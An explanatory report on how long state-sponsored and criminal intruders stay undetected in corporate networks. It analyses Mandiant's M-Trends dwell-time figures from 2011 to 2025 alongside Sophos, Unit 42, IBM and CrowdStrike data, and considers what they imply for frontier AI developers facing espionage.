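# How long state-sponsored intruders stay undetected in corporate networks, and what that implies for frontier AI developers

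## What dwell time measures and where the figures come from

In computer security, dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. The measure matters most for espionage. Governments employ or hire hackers to break into companies and collect information in secret, and the victim may find out after a week, after several years, or not at all. Possible targets include frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their secrets include research code, plans for future models, and model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

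Most published dwell times come from incident response, the investigation and clean-up of a break-in. Companies often hire outside firms for this work, and some of these firms publish statistics on their cases. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that has published such figures since 2010. The latest edition, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025. The figures cover only break-ins at Mandiant's clients, and only those that somebody found.

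### When the clock starts and stops

Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker "is present in an environment that has been ..." before someone detects the intrusion. Read literally, this counts from the moment the attacker gets in, but investigators almost never witness that moment and have to work backwards from traces. *M-Trends 2018* (2018) was more exact, counting days from the "first evidence of compromise". In the 2024 edition, Mandiant wrote only "from compromise to detection". The practice has probably stayed the same despite the change in wording, since investigators can count only from the evidence they find.

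An invented case shows how much can hang on this. Suppose a company deletes its login records after 90 days.

| Day | Event | What it means for the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intruder gets in through a flaw in the company's remote-access gateway | The real start |
| 210 | The intruder logs in to a file server with a stolen password | The oldest trace that still exists on day 300, so the recorded start |
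| 300 | An employee notices odd logins and raises the alarm | Detection: the clock stops |
| 345 | The company shuts the intruder out | Removal, which the clock ignores |

The intruder had used the stolen password many times before day 210, but the company had deleted the records of those logins by day 300, when the intrusion was detected. The recorded dwell time is therefore 90 days, although the intruder had been inside for 300 days at detection and 345 by removal.

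Other evidence can move the recorded start. If the company had kept a backup of the gateway from day 120, and investigators found the intruder's software in it, the recorded dwell time would double to 180 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar. Mandiant's investigators found BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that gives an intruder continuing remote control of a machine, in a series of espionage intrusions at American law firms, technology companies and service providers. In several cases someone had already removed the program, and the investigators could tell it had been there only by examining old backup images. In many cases the records of the original entry had expired.

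The days between detection and removal are less useful to an intruder, because the company can change passwords and move sensitive work elsewhere, but they still have some value. Yoder and colleagues report that at one victim, the intruder installed a fresh copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal server after the company had begun its response, with a timer that kept it inactive until a date months later. In *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT*, Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) describe intruders who replaced BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor in September 2025, but could not tell whether the intruders had planned the change or were reacting to investigators. Mandiant warned as early as its 2018 edition that state-sponsored attackers adapt to attempts to remove them and often target the same victim again after losing access. A company can therefore record a short dwell time even if the same intruder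 keeps returning.

### Median and mean

Dwell times range from hours to years, so it matters whether a firm publishes the median or the mean. If five hypothetical intrusions last 3, 8, 20, 45 and 1,095 days (three years) before detection, the median, or middle value, is 20 days. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of cases, is 1,171 ÷ 5, or about 234 days, which is not close to any of the five. If the longest intrusion had lasted six years, the mean would rise to about 453 days and the median would still be 20.

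Mandiant uses the median to limit the effect of outlying values. This is sensible for measuring how quickly a typical company notices a typical break-in, but less helpful to someone worried about spies, who is more interested in the outlying values. Mandiant's median dwell time was 14 days for all its 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage alone. Half of the espionage cases went undetected for longer than 122 days, and the median doesn't show how much longer.

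Averages also can't be compared directly with medians. CrowdStrike, another response firm, reported in an older casebook an average of 86 days between the first evidence of a compromise and its initial detection. Comparing that figure with one of Mandiant's medians would not show which firm's clients were quicker. Mandiant's own much-quoted figure for BRICKSTORM, 393 days, needs the same caution because it is an average over one campaign, and a few very long cases could account for much of it.

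### How companies find out, and what investigators can reconstruct

Mandiant sorts its cases by how the victim learned of the intrusion. In internal detection, the company finds the intrusion itself, for instance through a security alert or an employee who reports something strange. In external notification, an outsider, such as the police, a security firm or a business partner, tells the company. In the third category, the attacker tells the company, usually with a ransom note. This is normal in ransomware intrusions, where criminals encrypt the victim's data and have to reveal themselves to collect payment. Spies have no such reason to reveal themselves, so their victims have to find the intrusion themselves or hear about it from an outsider.

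Statistics differ in whether they count intrusions revealed by a ransom note as externally detected or put them in a separate category. In 2025, victims found 52% of Mandiant's cases themselves, outsiders reported 34% and attackers announced 14%. Mandiant's long-run chart, which goes back to 2011, has only two categories, so it combines outsiders and attackers into an external share of 48% for the same year. A falling external share in such a chart could mean that companies have become more watchful, or only that fewer criminals left notes.

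Much internal detection relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on computers and servers and raises alerts. Edge devices (the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways at the border of a network) usually cannot run it. According to Mandiant, their built-in storage often holds little beyond configuration files and the programs they need, so an investigator who suspects a particular device may find little to examine. Yoder and colleagues add that companies often have no proper inventory of these devices and leave their records out of the central system that security staff watch. This makes an intruder on an edge device harder to notice and to trace afterwards.

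How far back an investigation can go depends on log retention, the length of time an organisation keeps its activity records. Because storage costs money, organisations limit this time. Mandiant reports that many keep logs for 90 days and some for 360. EDR products often retain alerts for 180 days or more, but the detailed activity data behind them typically lasts only 7 to 30 days. Intruders also destroy evidence. In one set of recent investigations, Mandiant found that a suspected state-sponsored group had deleted login records, altered the dates on files, and run its malware from memory after erasing the copy on disk. Running from memory worked partly because the victims seldom restarted the affected machines. A company with 360 days of logs would have lost the records from the start of an intrusion that lasted 393 days, the average stay. That average counts only from the oldest evidence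 investigators could find.

### Who counts as a state-sponsored intruder

A state-sponsored intruder is a hacking group that analysts judge to work for a government or on its behalf. This includes private companies and criminal groups, which governments also direct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025). The report lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government has attributed to states, and identifies China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the leading sources.

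An espionage intrusion is a break-in meant to collect information, usually in secret and over a long period. Mandiant classifies groups by goal rather than sponsor, so its dwell times for espionage leave out state-sponsored groups that have other goals. For example, its 2025 data lists six North Korean groups that steal money for their government as financially motivated.

To attribute an intrusion, or judge who was behind it, investigators examine the intruder's methods and malware, then look for the servers the intruder used to control that malware. They combine this evidence with what they know about motive, such as who would want the victim's data, and with reports from other firms and government. They also test rival explanations, and they give their conclusion a confidence level. In the scheme that the Congressional Research Service sets out, high confidence means there is no reasonable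 doubt and no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are still possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

Security firms do much of the work of attributing intrusions, and most of it stops well short of naming a government. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) describes three tiers. Analysts first group traces, such as internet addresses, that seem to belong together. Next they profile whoever is behind those traces, for example as a group of amateurs or well-equipped criminals. Last, if they get that far, they name the intruder or its sponsor. Mandiant gives each new cluster of activity a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". Before promoting a cluster to an APT ("advanced persistent threat", the usual label for a state-sponsored group),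 its analysts want confidence about the sponsoring nation, the methods, the choice of targets and the motive. In 2017 FireEye, then Mandiant's owner, promoted four clusters while tracking more than a thousand uncategorized attackers.

The labels analysts give to intruders therefore change. After the SolarWinds break-ins of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management program, Mandiant first wrote about "UNC2452". Collier and Ronis recall that it merged that cluster into APT29, a Russian espionage group, only many months later. The label for the BRICKSTORM intrusions has changed too. In September 2025, Yoder and colleagues attributed them to UNC5221 and closely related clusters. Five months later, Ukhanov and colleagues wrote of UNC6201, which they noted overlaps with UNC5221, but they did not treat the two as one group. Mandiant suspects a Chinese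 connection in both. Relabelling does little harm to dwell-time figures, because an analyst can be fairly sure of the country and the purpose while unsure of the exact group.

Deception is a worse problem for attribution. According to the guide *six signals for threat attribution*, the malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang carried a header forged to imitate the work of the Lazarus Group, a North Korean team. Firms try to convey such doubts with graded labels. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "confirmed" only for full confidence, "suspected" for a link of high or moderate confidence, and "possible association" for a link of low confidence.

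The Congressional Research Service ranks court verdicts highest among sources for a claim, followed by grand jury indictments and then official statements. Firms' research ranks below these, partly because private analysts usually cannot see intercepted communications and other secret intelligence. News reports that rely on unnamed officials rank lower still, and a victim's own accusation counts as conjecture. Dwell-time statistics come almost entirely from firms' research, because courts and governments seldom rule on the individual break-ins in a response firm's files.

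Investigators also fail to establish a motive in a large share of cases. Of the groups Mandiant encountered in its 2025 investigations, 16% sought intelligence, 41% sought money, and 37% had no known goal. Some of the unknowns are presumably spies. An intruder removed on the third day has had little time to reveal its goal, so intrusions caught quickly may well be classed as unknown more often than those caught slowly. If so, the median dwell time for identified espionage somewhat overstates the median for all espionage. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one from lost logs, and the published figures are not enough to determine which is larger.

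### Why duration matters to a spy

An intruder who copies everything within reach on one night gets only what exists that night. That is enough to steal a finished design, a customer list or the weights of a trained model. An intruder who keeps access also gets new plans, code and messages as staff produce them, including discussions of what failed and what they will try next.

The BRICKSTORM intruders seem to have wanted this second kind of material. Yoder and colleagues found that they read the email of key individuals, in some cases developers and system administrators, and downloaded code from internal repositories. The researchers suggest that stolen code could help the intruders find new software flaws, and that access to a service provider could give them a way into its customers' networks. UNC5807, a Chinese espionage group whose activity largely matches what the press calls Salt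 Typhoon, depended even more directly on keeping its access. It captured live traffic passing through network equipment, according to Mandiant, and would get nothing new once the victim cut off that access.

Dwell time includes time spent anywhere in the network, and an intruder may spend months on a gateway without ever reaching the machines that hold the research. If the recorded start date is correct, dwell time is therefore an upper limit on how long the intruder could have been reading a particular team's work.

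## Mandiant's yearly figures, 2011 to 2025

The two latest editions of M-Trends each cover a calendar year of Mandiant's investigations into what the firm calls targeted attack activity. The term covers much more than spying. The 2025 cases include ransomware, data theft for extortion, payment fraud, and North Korean IT workers who took jobs under false identities to earn money for their government.

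Mandiant reports spending more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025, up from more than 450,000 in the year that *M-Trends 2025* (2025) covers. Neither year's edition gives the number of cases. SecurityWeek's *Mandiant Shares Insights Gained Through Hundreds of Attack Investigations*, which covers an early edition, puts the number only in the "hundreds".

The number of cases for 2025 can be inferred because Mandiant gives many of its percentages to one decimal place, and each must correspond to a whole number of cases. A total of 412 fits all six shares in the breakdown by duration and all 17 in the breakdown by industry. Dividing the 412 into 54 ransomware cases and 358 others reproduces the separate duration figures for those two groups. The regional breakdowns fit 292 cases in the Americas, 67 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 51 in Japan and Asia Pacific, which add up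 to 410, two short of 412. These counts are inferences, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The start date used to calculate dwell time is uncertain in many cases. In 34% of its 2024 investigations, Mandiant could not establish how the intruder got in, and took this as a sign that victims' logging and detection were weak. It found that the intruder had removed traces in about a quarter of its 2025 investigations.

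### The medians by year

The table gives the global median dwell time for each year and the share of victims who found the intrusion themselves. From 2015, Mandiant also gives separate medians for intrusions found by the victim and those found by outsiders.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Share of victims who found it themselves | Median, victim found it (days) | Median, someone else told the victim (days) |
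|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% | – | – |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% | – | – |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% | 9 | 13 |
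| 2024 | 11 | 43% | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% | 9 | 25 (a narrower category) |

The median rose from 10 to 11 days in 2024. Mandiant called this the first increase since it began publishing M-Trends in 2010, but its table shows an earlier one, from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017. Both increases were very small. The rise to 14 days in 2025 is larger, and it is the first time in the series that the median has risen two years in a row.

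The share of intrusions that victims detected themselves has changed less steadily than the median dwell time. It rose from 6% in 2011 to 37% in 2012, and has since moved between 31% and 62% with no consistent trend. The share was higher in 2017 than in 2025, although the median dwell time in 2017 was about seven times as long.

### Whether outsiders became slower in 2025

In 2025 the median time an intruder went undetected was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion, 7 when the attacker disclosed it, and about 25 when an outsider reported it. (Mandiant gives 25 days in its text and long-run table but 26 in a chart.) Mandiant describes the 25 days as a significant increase from 11 in 2024, which would mean outsiders had become much slower at spotting intrusions.

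The two figures measure different things. The 11-day median in Mandiant's 2025 edition covers all "external notification", which includes ransom notes from attackers as well as notices from outsiders. The same edition also gives separate medians of 26 days for outsiders and 5 for attackers, as does *M-Trends 2025*, a blog post introducing that edition (Kutscher, 2025). The 2026 edition's category, "external entity notification", excludes attackers. The median for outsiders alone was therefore 26 days in 2024 and 25 or 26 in 2025, which is no real change.

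The 25-day median probably excludes cases revealed by ransom notes. Outsiders reported 34% of the 2025 cases and attackers announced 14%, and half of the attackers' announcements came within 7 days. For the combined median to reach 25 days, almost none of the remaining announcements could have come before day 25, which is unlikely because extortionists want their money soon.

The median still seems to have risen under the old, wider definition, but by less. Mandiant's regional figures for 2025 still appear to count ransom notes as external, and the lowest is 17 days, for the Americas. The median for all regions together cannot be lower than the lowest regional median, so the figure comparable to the 11 days of 2024 was probably between 17 and 25.

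### How the cases spread out

Mandiant also sorts its cases into six bands by duration, which bring out the long cases that a median hides.

| Time before detection | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 15% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 16% | 17.6% | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 18% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
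| 5 years or more | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The share of intrusions that went unnoticed for more than six months fell from 32% in 2018 to under 12% in 2025. Of 412 cases, about 25 had lasted more than a year, one of them more than five.

The share of long intrusions can fall even if their number does not. If a firm investigates 100 break-ins one year and 250 a few years later, and 30 in each year are more than six months old, the share drops from 30% to 12%, roughly the change in Mandiant's figures. Mandiant does not publish its number of cases for 2018, so readers cannot rule this out from the table.

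A serious espionage campaign can also barely affect these statistics. Mandiant found the BRICKSTORM backdoor in 1.2% of its 2025 investigations, which would be about five cases. Although stays in the campaign averaged 393 days, so few cases can hardly have affected a median taken across 412.

### Regions

| Region | 2024 median (days) | 2025 median (days) | 2025, victim found it | 2025, someone else told the victim | Implied cases, 2025 |
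|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 10 | 12 | 9 | 17 | 292 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 27 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 67 |
| Japan and Asia Pacific | 6 | 15 | 7 | 38 | 51 |

About seven in ten of the cases come from the Americas, so the global median mainly reflects cases there. The medians for the other two regions are based on only a few dozen cases each, so they change sharply from year to year. The median for Japan and Asia Pacific more than doubled in a year. Mandiant attributes this to several stealthy intrusions, including espionage, and to criminals who studied their victims for months before diverting a payment.

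In Europe, the Middle East and Africa the median fell by a week, even though Mandiant found an Iranian espionage group there that had stayed in its victims' networks for periods ranging from months to more than two years. The region still has the longest median of the three. This may be partly because few attackers there announce themselves. Mandiant recorded this in 3% of the region's 2024 cases, against 18% in the Americas. Even without ransomware cases, the 2024 median was 36 days there and 12 days in each of the other regions. Victims in the region may be worse at noticing intruders or may face different kinds of intruders, and with so few cases the gap could also be partly luck.

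### Why the median fell

Mandiant has usually credited defenders when dwell times have fallen. The median dropped from 16 days to 10 in 2023, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024* (2024) described defenders as "continuing to get better at identifying compromises". A press release for the same edition, carried by Medianet (2024), put more weight on ransomware, attributing the shorter dwell times to its rise from 18% to 23% of incidents. It added that victims had found 46% of intrusions themselves, up from 37%.

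Outside commentators focused on ransomware, because a ransom note ends the dwell time even if the victim's security staff have noticed nothing. Security Boulevard's informal commentary *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) pointed out that the median dwell time for ransomware had dropped from 9 days to 5, and remarked that detection had improved partly because the attacker "helped a bit more". SecurityWeek also judged that ransomware skewed the dwell time and many of the edition's other figures. Mandiant accepted that ransomware helps to bring the number down but still called the result a big win for defenders.

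The critics are right that ransomware lowers the median, but it accounts for less of the fall than they imply. From 2020 to 2022, the share of Mandiant's cases in which intruders tried to make money fell from 38% to 30% and then 26%. The median time intruders went undetected also fell, from 24 days to 16, although it should have risen if extortion had been driving it.

The change in 2023 does not look much like an effect of ransomware either. More ransomware should increase the share of intrusions that last a week or less, but that share rose only from 42% to 43.3%. The larger changes were in intrusions lasting 8 to 30 days, which rose from 16% to 22.7% of cases, and in those lasting one to five years, which fell from 11% to 6%.

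Excluding ransomware, about 59% of the 2025 cases came to light within 30 days and 13% took more than six months. In 2018, the shares for all cases, including ransomware, were 31% and 32%. Messages from the attacker revealed 10% of the non-ransomware cases in 2025, because thieves who steal data without encrypting anything also demand payment. Even if all of those messages arrived within 30 days, about 55% of the remaining cases would still have come to light in that time. Something other than extortion has therefore made the typical case much shorter since 2018.

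Better detection is the obvious candidate to explain the decline, and the separate medians in the yearly table support it. The overall median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, although the share of intrusions victims found themselves barely changed, from 47% to 52%. The median for intrusions that victims found fell from 56 days to 9. For intrusions reported by someone else, it fell from 320 days to 25, even though the 2025 figure excludes intrusions quickly revealed by ransom notes.

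But the same numbers could result if intrusions had become easier to notice, even if defenders had not improved. Mandiant sees only the companies that hire it, and their reasons for hiring it may have changed greatly since 2011. Between 2024 and 2025 alone, technology companies rose from 10.6% to 17% of its cases, and financial companies fell from 17.4% to 14.6%.

The types of attack also change. In several 2025 incidents, Mandiant found that intruders had exploited a newly discovered flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a widely used business platform, and had done little more than establish a foothold and look around. SAP published a fix in April. A company that checks its servers after hearing such news may find a recent intruder within days, but that is little evidence that it would catch a patient one using a flaw that nobody else knows about.

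Separating better detection from easier cases would require the median for the same kind of intrusion in every year, but Mandiant's long-run table combines all kinds. The 2025 median for espionage alone gives some indication. At 122 days, it is longer than the median for all cases in every year since 2016. Unless espionage cases used to last far longer than that, most of the improvement has not extended to them. The fall from 416 days to 14 is therefore good evidence that companies now notice the typical intrusion sooner, but weak evidence that they notice espionage sooner.

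### Why it rose again

Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-term espionage and to the North Korean IT workers, whose cases also had a median of 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) likewise argues that the firm responded to enough such cases in 2025 to move the global figure. A post on Mandiant's blog instead describes the rise as a likely result of attackers' "growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". The first explanation could hold even if intruders had not become harder to catch, since it requires only that Mandiant handled more of the long-running cases.

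The published figures fit the first explanation better. The share of intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 43% to 52%, and the median time they took fell from 10 days to 9. One would expect the opposite if intruders in general had become harder to catch. Intrusions of more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6% of the total. The growth was in intrusions lasting between a week and six months, the range that includes 122 days.

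The number of espionage groups in the investigations also rose, from about 24 in 2024 (8% of 302 groups) to about 46 in 2025 (16% of 288).

Replacing about 15 quick cases with slow ones would be enough to raise the median from 11 days to 14. Of the 412 cases in 2025, about 171 lasted a week or less, and the midpoint, around the 206th case, fell on day 14. About 35 cases therefore fell between day 8 and day 14, or five per day, so a three-day rise takes about 15 cases. Twenty-two additional espionage groups, each with at least one victim, could easily have caused that rise without the North Koreans.

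Several other factors could have contributed, though Mandiant gives them less prominence. One is that ransomware fell from 21% of cases in 2024 to 13% in 2025. In 2024, 56.5% of ransomware cases came to light within a week, compared with 42.2% of other cases. If those rates had held in 2025, the smaller share of ransomware would have lowered the overall figure from 45.1% to about 44%. It actually fell to 41.5%, so the decline in ransomware's share explains about one point of the 3.6-point fall.

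Some criminals also waited longer before revealing themselves. The malware Mandiant found most often in 2025 belonged to an extortion campaign under the CL0P name against users of Oracle's business software. The break-ins began in August, or possibly July, and the extortion emails went out in September, so some victims probably went weeks without knowing. Mandiant found this malware in 3.2% of its investigations, or about 13 cases, none of which involved espionage. That is close to the number of cases needed to move the median by three days.

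The IT workers don't fit this measure well, because the companies had hired them and given them accounts, whereas most intruders have to break in and hide. Their dwell time is presumably about how long they worked before someone discovered their false identity, which took more than a year in several cases. These cases show how well companies vet the people they hire, which is a real security problem, but they have little bearing on how quickly security staff detect a break-in.

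Finally, the rise may be mostly chance. If two years of about 412 cases each were random draws from the same pool, their medians would typically differ by two or three days.

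## Espionage and ransomware compared across datasets

Spies and ransomware gangs often break into companies in similar ways, but spies tend to stay hidden much longer. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time was 122 days for espionage and 9 days for ransomware. Mandiant counts an intrusion as ransomware if it involved a group whose main goal is to encrypt data for payment, or gave such a group access, so the category includes break-ins that the victim stopped before any data was encrypted.

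The table splits the year's cases into ransomware and everything else. The numbers of cases are inferred from the percentages.

| Time before detection | Ransomware (about 54 cases) | All other intrusions (about 358 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| 1 to 5 years | 0% | 6.7% |
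| 5 years or more | 0% | 0.3% |

None of the 54 ransomware intrusions lasted more than a year, compared with 7.0% of the others. This could be chance in so small a sample, but that is unlikely. If 7.0% of ransomware intrusions also lasted more than a year, a sample of 54 would contain about four such cases on average, and would contain none only about 2% of the time.

The right-hand column combines espionage with fraud, data theft, and many intrusions of unknown purpose. Mandiant does not publish the same breakdown for espionage alone, so the share of espionage intrusions that last more than a year is unknown, though it is presumably well above 7.0%.

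### Why ransomware comes to light sooner

Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, and they announced 44% of the ransomware intrusions in 2025. They also have reason to hurry, because they earn nothing until they make their demand and could lose their access at any time before then. To some extent, they can choose when the victim finds out. According to Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a yearly study of the security firm's own cases, they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours.

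Spies have more incentive than ransomware criminals to stay hidden, because discovery cuts off their supply of new information. Mandiant says the two groups are diverging, with criminals seeking immediate impact and spies seeking persistence.

The median for ransomware depends on how the victim found out:

| Who revealed the ransomware intrusion | Median dwell time (days) | Implied cases |
|---|---|---|
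| The attacker | 5 | 24 |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security firm | 8 | 8 |
| The victim's own staff or tools | 12 | 22 |

The 5-day median mainly measures how quickly gangs work. It would be about the same if the victims had no security staff at all.

The 12-day median is surprising because noticing a gang before its ransom note arrives should take less time than waiting for the note. A likely reason is that the fastest gangs encrypt everything before victims can notice them. If a gang does this on day 4, the case counts as one that the attacker revealed, so the cases victims discover themselves mostly involve slower gangs.

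Ransom notes also hide slow detection. Suppose a company's staff would need 100 days to notice any intruder. If a ransomware gang sends its note on day 5, the dwell time is 5 days, but a spy who sends no note would go unnoticed for 100. The 12-day median is therefore no evidence that the same staff would catch a quiet intruder in 12 days.

Ransom notes probably do not explain the whole difference, because ransomware gangs also do more that could set off an alert. To pressure a victim, they have to reach many machines, and in 2025 Mandiant found them targeting backups, login systems and the software that runs virtual machines. A spy who wants one team's email can leave most of the network alone.

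Specialisation has made criminals even faster. In 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, one group broke in and another carried out the rest of the attack. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off to the second fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to advertise its access on criminal forums and wait for a buyer, but now it often installs the second group's malware automatically as part of the original infection.

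Those 22 seconds are not a dwell time, and the second group may not use its access until later. In one 2025 case, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after the first malware appeared, and the ransomware group began exploring the network about 45 minutes after that. It then stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and encrypted the victim's systems. At another company, which was still recovering from a ransomware attack, someone ran a second booby-trapped program and let in a new group. This time the security team removed the intruders within two hours, and Mandiant credits the speed to the team being on alert after the first attack.

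The hand-off also makes it harder to tell when dwell time starts. Mandiant excludes the first group's activity from its statistics on ransomware gangs' malware. If it also excludes that activity from the gangs' dwell times, the true times are longer than the reported ones in cases where access was on sale for weeks.

### Removing ransomware from the total

The median dwell time across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, compared with 122 days for espionage. Ransomware explains little of this gap, because it makes up only 13% of the cases and removing it barely changes the median.

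Excluding the 54 ransomware cases from the 412 leaves 358, with a median time to discovery of probably around 17 days. Of these, 145 (40.5%) were discovered within a week, compared with 41.5% of the full set, and another 67 were discovered between day 8 and day 30. The median case is about the 179th, roughly halfway through those 67, which would put it at about day 19 if they were spread evenly over the period. The true figure is probably slightly lower because cases in the full set are concentrated towards the start of the period.

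Ransomware therefore accounts for about 3 of the 108 days between the two medians. Most of the gap comes from other short intrusions. Of the non-ransomware cases, 212 were discovered within 30 days, about half of all the cases the firm investigated.

Few of these can have been other kinds of extortion or theft. Mandiant found attempts to make money in 30% of its investigations, or about 124. Subtracting the 54 ransomware cases leaves 70, and some of those lasted for months. So at least 142 intrusions, about a third of the total, were discovered within a month with no sign that the intruder had tried to make money. Some were probably espionage. In many others, the intruder may have done too little to reveal a motive.

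A company therefore cannot estimate how long a spy might stay in its network by adjusting the overall median for ransomware. Even with ransomware cases removed, the typical intruder was noticed within three weeks.

### Cases that do not fit the contrast

The North Korean IT workers, whose median dwell time was also 122 days, earn money for their government only while they keep their jobs, so they have the same reason as spies to stay unnoticed. This suggests that dwell time depends less on who sponsors an intruder than on whether the intruder gains by staying.

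The exact match between the two medians is probably a coincidence. Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the cases in which Mandiant could establish how the intruder got in. That is at most about 25 cases, most of which involved IT workers. One or two more cases could have moved the IT workers' median by weeks.

State-sponsored groups that steal money should go undetected for about as long as other thieves, rather than as long as spies. The victim of a large cryptocurrency theft is likely to notice soon after the money is gone, whoever took it. Mandiant's espionage median of 122 days excludes these groups, so the median for all state-sponsored hacking is probably shorter.

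Some criminals move slowly. The fraudsters in Asia studied their victims for months before diverting a payment because they had to learn how those companies handled invoices. In another campaign, in the first half of 2025, callers persuaded employees to approve a malicious version of a legitimate business application, which then copied the company's data. The extortion notes came so much later that Google's analysts track the extortion as a separate cluster of activity.

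Data thieves seem to wait longer than ransomware gangs before making contact. The median wait was 7 days for all intrusions that the attacker revealed and 5 for ransomware alone, so the median for the rest must have been at least 7. A thief who has already copied the data and left risks less by waiting, because the victim can no longer stop the theft.

Espionage intrusions can also be short, and investigators may not recognise the short ones as espionage. In July 2025, several groups exploited the same flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a program that companies use to share documents. Mandiant found that most of them, including a suspected Chinese espionage group, had only established a foothold and looked around. Another group used the flaw to deploy ransomware. A victim that removed either intruder on the second day might have struggled to tell whether it was a spy or a ransomware group.

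### Other firms' figures

Commentators often quote several other yearly figures alongside Mandiant's. Some come from security companies that respond to break-ins, such as Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, whose response team, Unit 42, publishes the *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Others come from a survey of breached organisations that IBM (2026) sponsors and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a trade-press summary of that survey, gives the average time to identify a breach as 183 days.

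CrowdStrike publishes "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The article *IBM Data Reveals Economic Ceiling of Traditional Cybersecurity Approaches* gives the latest average as 29 minutes.

| Source | Population | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest figure | Separate figure for state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | About 412 client cases in 2025 | First evidence of the intruder | Detection | Median 14 days | For espionage only: 122 days |
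| Sophos | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025, mostly at smaller firms | Start of the attack | Detection | Median 3 days | No |
| Unit 42 | More than 750 cases, October 2024 to September 2025, at organisations of all sizes | Initial compromise | Confirmed data theft | Median 2 days | No |
| IBM | 602 breached organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | The breach | The organisation identifies it | Mean 183 days | No |
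| CrowdStrike | Intrusions by criminal groups | First machine compromised | Move to another machine | Mean 29 minutes | No |

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report does sort breaches by motive, including espionage, but it mainly counts how breaches happen and has no headline figure for how long intruders stay.

The latest figures range from half an hour to six months, largely because they measure different things. Only Mandiant and Sophos measure dwell time. Mandiant's median is 14 days and Sophos's is 3, but they come from very different sets of companies.

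Sophos works mainly for small firms. In its data, 84% of organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half have 250 or fewer. About 69% of its cases come from customers whose networks it already monitors, and the median dwell time in those cases was 2 days. The median was 5 days for companies that called in its response team, a group more like Mandiant's clients, and 6 days for the response team's cases that did not involve ransomware.

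The median can change with the mix of customers, even if nobody detects intruders any faster. In the previous edition, it fell from 4 days to 2, which SecurityBrief UK attributed to the inclusion of monitored customers for the first time. The latest median of 3 days therefore cannot be compared with figures from before that change.

Missing records probably shorten the Sophos figures too. The firm found that the number of cases missing records because of short log retention had doubled in a year, mainly because many firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours.

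Sophos does not separate state actors and would have trouble doing so, because it could not attribute 84% of its data-theft cases to any known group. Its investigators often see intruders enter quietly, copy data and leave without contacting the victim. The firm assumes that these thieves hope to make money from the data later, and most of them probably do. But a competent spy would leave much the same traces, so some of these cases could be espionage. The share of espionage is probably lower than at Mandiant, because Sophos's clients are mostly small companies, about a fifth of them manufacturers.

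The Unit 42 and CrowdStrike figures measure how fast attackers move, regardless of whether anyone has noticed them. In the same break-in, an intruder could reach a second machine in 29 minutes, steal data after two days and remain undetected for 122 days.

The time to theft is still useful because it indicates how much of an intrusion comes after the first loss of data. Unit 42's median of two days is close to Sophos's figure of about 79 hours from the start of an attack to the theft of data. In the Sophos cases, detection followed less than two hours later. This gap is probably short because criminals often steal data just before they encrypt the rest or make their demand. A spy who steals data in the first week does not announce it, so the victim may not know for months.

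Unit 42 describes state-sponsored attacks separately, and its descriptions broadly agree with Mandiant's. In one year-long campaign it describes, intruders installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor at IT service providers and other technology companies. Mandiant found the same backdoor in its own long-running cases. But Unit 42's time figures combine all types of intruder. It also selected its cases partly to highlight new trends, so its median may not represent even its own clients.

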